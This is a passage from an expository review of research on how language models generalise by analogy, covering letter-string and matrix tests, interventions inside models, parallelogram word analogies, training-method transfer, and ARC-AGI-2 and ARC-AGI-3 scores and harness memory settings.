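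## How far language models generalise by relations

The theorems about causal models hold an agent's variables fixed. Analogy tests change the things in a situation but keep the relations between them, and researchers have given language models many such tests since 2022. The results are hard to interpret because a model trained on much of the web may complete an analogy either by using the shared relation or by drawing on something very similar in its training data.

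### Letter strings and altered alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles, which require very little background knowledge, to study analogy. Harder versions double each letter, reverse the order, or replace the letters with words such as "cold", "cool" and "warm".

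Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and GPT-3 did better on average. GPT-3 also scored above the average of 40 students on the Digit Matrices, three-by-three grids of digits with the last cell missing, although the best student solved every one. Webb and colleagues invented the matrices for the study, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. The students and GPT-3 tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for matrices.

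These puzzles show the solver both halves of the analogy, much as the students could reread the fortress story and knew they should use it. The puzzles therefore test whether a model can map one situation onto another, but not whether it would recall the right situation.

Letter-string puzzles also rely on the order of the alphabet, which is common in a model's training text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore moved up to 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the solver the new alphabet with each puzzle. In one alphabet, b and u swap places, so the letter after a is u.

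On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives averages of 75.3% for 136 people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. On more complex puzzles, people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the contrast was weaker.

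Replacing the digits in the matrices with symbols made little difference to the performance of either the models or people. Moving the missing cell away from the bottom right corner worsened the models' performance but not people's. When the task was to pick an analogous story, the order of the answers affected the models' choices. So the models could handle some new surface features, but they depended on details of the format that did not affect people.

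In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that altered alphabets also test counting. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t, and one puzzle changes q a h v to q a h m, where m is two places after v. The same change turns k w b f into k w b t. A solver has to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting.

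When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up letters' positions in the alphabet and solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people. It did equally well with an alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up. Without code, it did significantly worse. In 23 of its 50 errors with code, it applied a different valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the letters.

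This is good evidence that GPT-4's trouble with altered alphabets was not mainly a failure to see the analogy. But the two versions differed in more than their ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, so finding the next letter can't have been the whole problem. Counting also doesn't obviously explain why the order of the answers mattered.

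### Newer models on similar tests

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Petersen and colleagues describe another comparison by Musker and colleagues, in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies that depend on meaning, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse.

The strongest models of late 2026 do very well on a related test, ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. As with letter strings, the solver applies the same relation to new material, but here each puzzle has a new rule to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results*. The low scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the altered-alphabet experiment are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now, although ARC-AGI-2 doesn't repeat that experiment.

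Small models still have trouble with ordinary letter strings. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two of them with examples of the rule in the prompt. After two examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous one, as in b c d to a c d, was harder. One model, from Google's Gemma family, always copied the last letter but got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It may not have worked out the rule, or it may have worked it out but been unable to apply it.

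### Encoding a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, separated these two possibilities by intervening inside language models. They used analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model could name both authors when asked directly, so missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. They also dropped analogies the model could complete without the first pair.

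The researchers first blocked the end of the sentence from attending to each earlier part. Blocking attention to *Persuasion* had little effect, but blocking attention to Jane Austen or *1984* in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. They then copied the internal representations of these names into another prompt, which made the model describe them in words. Facts about the individual author or book were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" was missing much more often when the model had failed.

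Two interventions tested whether wrong answers could be corrected. The first replaced the opening pair with another that had the same relation and had led to a correct answer elsewhere. For the cases that were still wrong, the other intervention copied the representation of the second item (here, Jane Austen) onto the word "as", which links the two halves.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected by a new first pair | Remaining errors corrected by copying | Corrected in total |
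|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

These models process text from left to right, so the representation of the first pair doesn't depend on what follows. A pair that worked in one analogy therefore supplies the same information in another. More than 60% of the failures occurred even though that information was present. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as much of an obstacle as encoding it.

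The size of the second effect is less certain, because the reported figure comes from the combination of layers that gave the largest improvement. The interventions also covered only three relations, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. Still, the models failed in a different way from the students given the tumour problem. Most of those students could apply the general's plan once they had a hint, whereas the models often could not use the first pair even though it was in the prompt.

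Lee and colleagues also studied how models choose between an analogous story and one that merely shares words with the original. They compared each candidate story with the original by counting the pairs of words, one from each story, whose internal representations were each other's closest match. They divided this count by the number of words in the shorter story to get an alignment score. The analogous story had the higher score when a model chose correctly, while the misleading story had the higher score in most layers when the model chose wrongly.

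In one example, water matched air and a house matched lungs. These matches are one-to-one, like those of the structure-mapping engine, but they come from similarity between representations. The model processes the stories together, so its representation of the second story can depend on the first, unlike an embedding computed in advance. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether altering the alignment changed the answers, so the alignment may accompany correct answers without causing them.

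### Word analogies as parallelograms

An older theory makes the link between relations and similarity exact. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a space and that a relation is the difference between two points. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a solver computes

B − A + C

and picks the word nearest to the result. If man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2) and king at (4, 1), the result is (4, 2), where queen should be. The four words form a parallelogram. This is recall by similarity with a relation built into the query.

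Earlier research had found that people's answers often fit a simpler rule of choosing a word similar to C. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked whether the theory was wrong or people were just bad at producing analogies. They gave six language models 846 analogies that people had already completed, and had 390 people rate a large sample of the answers.

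Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. This was mostly because people more often gave unusual, weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people.

The researchers measured how well each answer completed a parallelogram in GloVe, a set of word embeddings based on which words occur together. Where the models' answers fitted better than people's, the models also tended to get better ratings. An answer's similarity to C, the third term of the analogy, did not help and slightly reduced the models' advantage. But it predicted the full range of words that people and models produced better than the parallelogram did. Similarly, people recalled the stories about Karla the hawk by surface features but judged them by relations.

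The parallelogram theory seems to describe good answers better than it describes how models find them. In the four models that Liu and colleagues could examine internally, parallelograms predicted the ratings at most half as well as parallelograms in GloVe did. So a model can give an answer that fits a parallelogram without using one to find it, at least in the representations they examined.

### Gains at graded distances

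In an analogy test, the source is in the prompt, whereas a model that learns by training has to store what it learned in its weights and use it later. The programming experiment in *The Generalization Spectrum* compared reinforcement learning with giving the model a solved example in the prompt. It also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at points where each model solved about 60% of the original 64 problems. Otherwise, a model that had memorised more problems might seem to transfer more. The table shows success rates on the other problems.

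| Test problem | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new programming language | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Same problem, new story | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Different problem, same category | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Problem chosen without regard to the original | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning helped with a new programming language but hardly at all when the same problem was given a new story. In one pair, the same program solves both problems. The first has a girl crossing a maze two squares wide, where some squares turn to lava and back. The new story has a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines, where segments close and reopen.

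Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts by cause. On the original problems, fine-tuning reduced the number of attempts that used an unsuitable algorithm from 116 to 62, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 44. With new stories, fine-tuning reduced the number only from 177 to 172, but reinforcement learning reduced it to 125. The fine-tuned model had mostly learned which algorithm went with which text.

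The source of the solutions may matter as much as the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions instead of the reference solutions, it kept more of its gains on distant problems. The advantage of reinforcement learning on distant problems seems fragile. With 256 training problems instead of 64, the methods performed about equally on the two most distant kinds, as they did with a different model. The difference on closer problems was more consistent.

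The researchers also tested whether a search could find the right solved example for a problem with a new story. Embedding search picked it from 64 solved examples in 47.5% of cases, and the success rate on those problems was 0.44. A language model that read all 64 problem statements picked it every time, which raised the success rate to 0.64. When the model could read only the first 240 characters of each statement, it rarely found even an identical problem. Reading the full statements took about 28,000 tokens, even for this very small memory.

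Neither method found the paired example when the new problem shared only a category with it. This is weak evidence that the methods fail to detect structure, because several of the 64 problems could belong to the same category and be just as relevant as the paired example.

Hints helped the model, as they help people. When the prompt already contained the right example, telling the model that the new problem had the same solution but a different description raised its success rate from 64.4% to 71.7%. Also giving it an outline of the algorithm raised the rate to 80.1%. So the model sometimes missed a correspondence between two problems even when both were in its prompt.

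### Games with no stated rules

All these tests give the model examples from which it can infer a relation. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026, instead requires the model to collect its own evidence. It consists of 135 hand-made games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels often build on rules from earlier ones.

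A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model loses points for failing a level or for taking more actions than that median. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score, so the score measures how much experience a model needs rather than how much computation it uses.

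The median for each level excludes people who fail it, so the standard is higher than average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

At first, no leading model scored above about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It also describes how the two models failed, based on 160 recorded attempts.

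Some of the failures were negative transfer from surface features. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

Other mistakes carried over between levels of the same game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, an assumption that worked there only by coincidence. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same assumption and never recovered.

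Scores rose quickly in the second half of the year. The table gives some of the results listed by ARC Prize, with ARC-AGI-2 for comparison.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
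| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inferring a rule from given examples is not enough for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, but one scored 72% on ARC-AGI-3 and the other less than 3%. Some of this gap may come from the software that connects a model to the games, because that software determines what the model can remember.

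### What a model remembers between moves

The official harness, the software around the model, originally deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the old harness, the model had to work out the game afresh before every move. The new harness kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

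ARC Prize then began to report two sets of results. Its standard harness treats all models alike and lets each model choose which notes to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own way of preserving reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
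|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's performance with the Provider Adapter. It had a large but inconsistent effect with the standard harness, where the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Much of the model's difficulty with the standard harness therefore came from failing to retain its earlier conclusions.

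This use of memory differs from looking up old tasks. The preserved reasoning contains guesses about the current game, such as which object blocks a path, and the model needs them on the next move and the next level. Without them, it has to infer the same relations again.

### Writing the rules as a program

GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it in its notes. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several moving parts and listed, in order, which ones to extend or shorten. Such notes leave out most of the picture and keep what the model needs for planning.

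ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, and the model built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Schema, a system built for ARC-AGI-3, works mainly by writing each game's rules as a program and testing them. Suppose a model has written the rule that a pushed block always moves one square. It can run the program on every move recorded so far and compare the results with the actual screens. If a block once stayed put because another block stood behind it, the program's prediction is wrong and the model has to revise the rule. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the model can use it to search for a winning plan without taking any actions in the game.

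A program that reproduces the record can still be wrong. If the player has pushed only red blocks, the record fits both "all blocks move" and "only red blocks move", and the model has to push a blue one to find out which is true. The program makes such mistakes easier to detect because it makes definite predictions for cases the model has not yet tried.

A harness doesn't have to be specialised to do well. Strands Agents, which used PRO-LONG's approach in its own agent software, reports that keeping the history in a searchable log gave scores similar to Schema's with a sixth to a quarter of the tokens. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs in PRO-LONG too, so this comparison doesn't show that programs are unnecessary.

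### Learning a game and carrying it to another

The best models can now work out unfamiliar rules through interaction, with little experience. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike many real situations, are deterministic and have definite goals, and it doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

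To finish a game, a model also has to carry rules from one level to the next. This is mostly near transfer, since the levels usually share objects and controls as well as rules. The scores show how many actions a model took in each game. They don't show whether it carried relations over from other games or tasks, because they don't include how many actions it would have taken without a particular earlier experience.

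The models must draw on prior knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's route-finding program relied on general search methods, which work on any maze described as places and moves. Prior knowledge also contributed to the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which recalled earlier games because they looked similar. Better models may score higher because they choose more useful knowledge to carry over, or because they are quicker to drop a bad analogy and learn from the new game itself.

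Training could also have made the games more familiar. If a developer trained a model on thousands of invented grid games, each test game would still be new to it but typical of the games it trained on, like the disguised mazes of Zheng and colleagues. A high score would then show that the model had learned how to learn such games, but not how well it would handle a very different kind of task.

A direct test would resemble Hinrichs and Forbus's, in which an agent learned each new game with and without experience of an earlier one. A model could first learn one game, then play a second with the same rules but different pictures and controls, and a third with the same pictures but different rules. Compared with a model that had not played the first game, one that carried over relations should need fewer actions in the second, and one that relied on appearance should need more in the third.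 The games would have to be harder than those in ARC-AGI-3, because a model that already finishes a level in half the usual number of actions has little room to improve.
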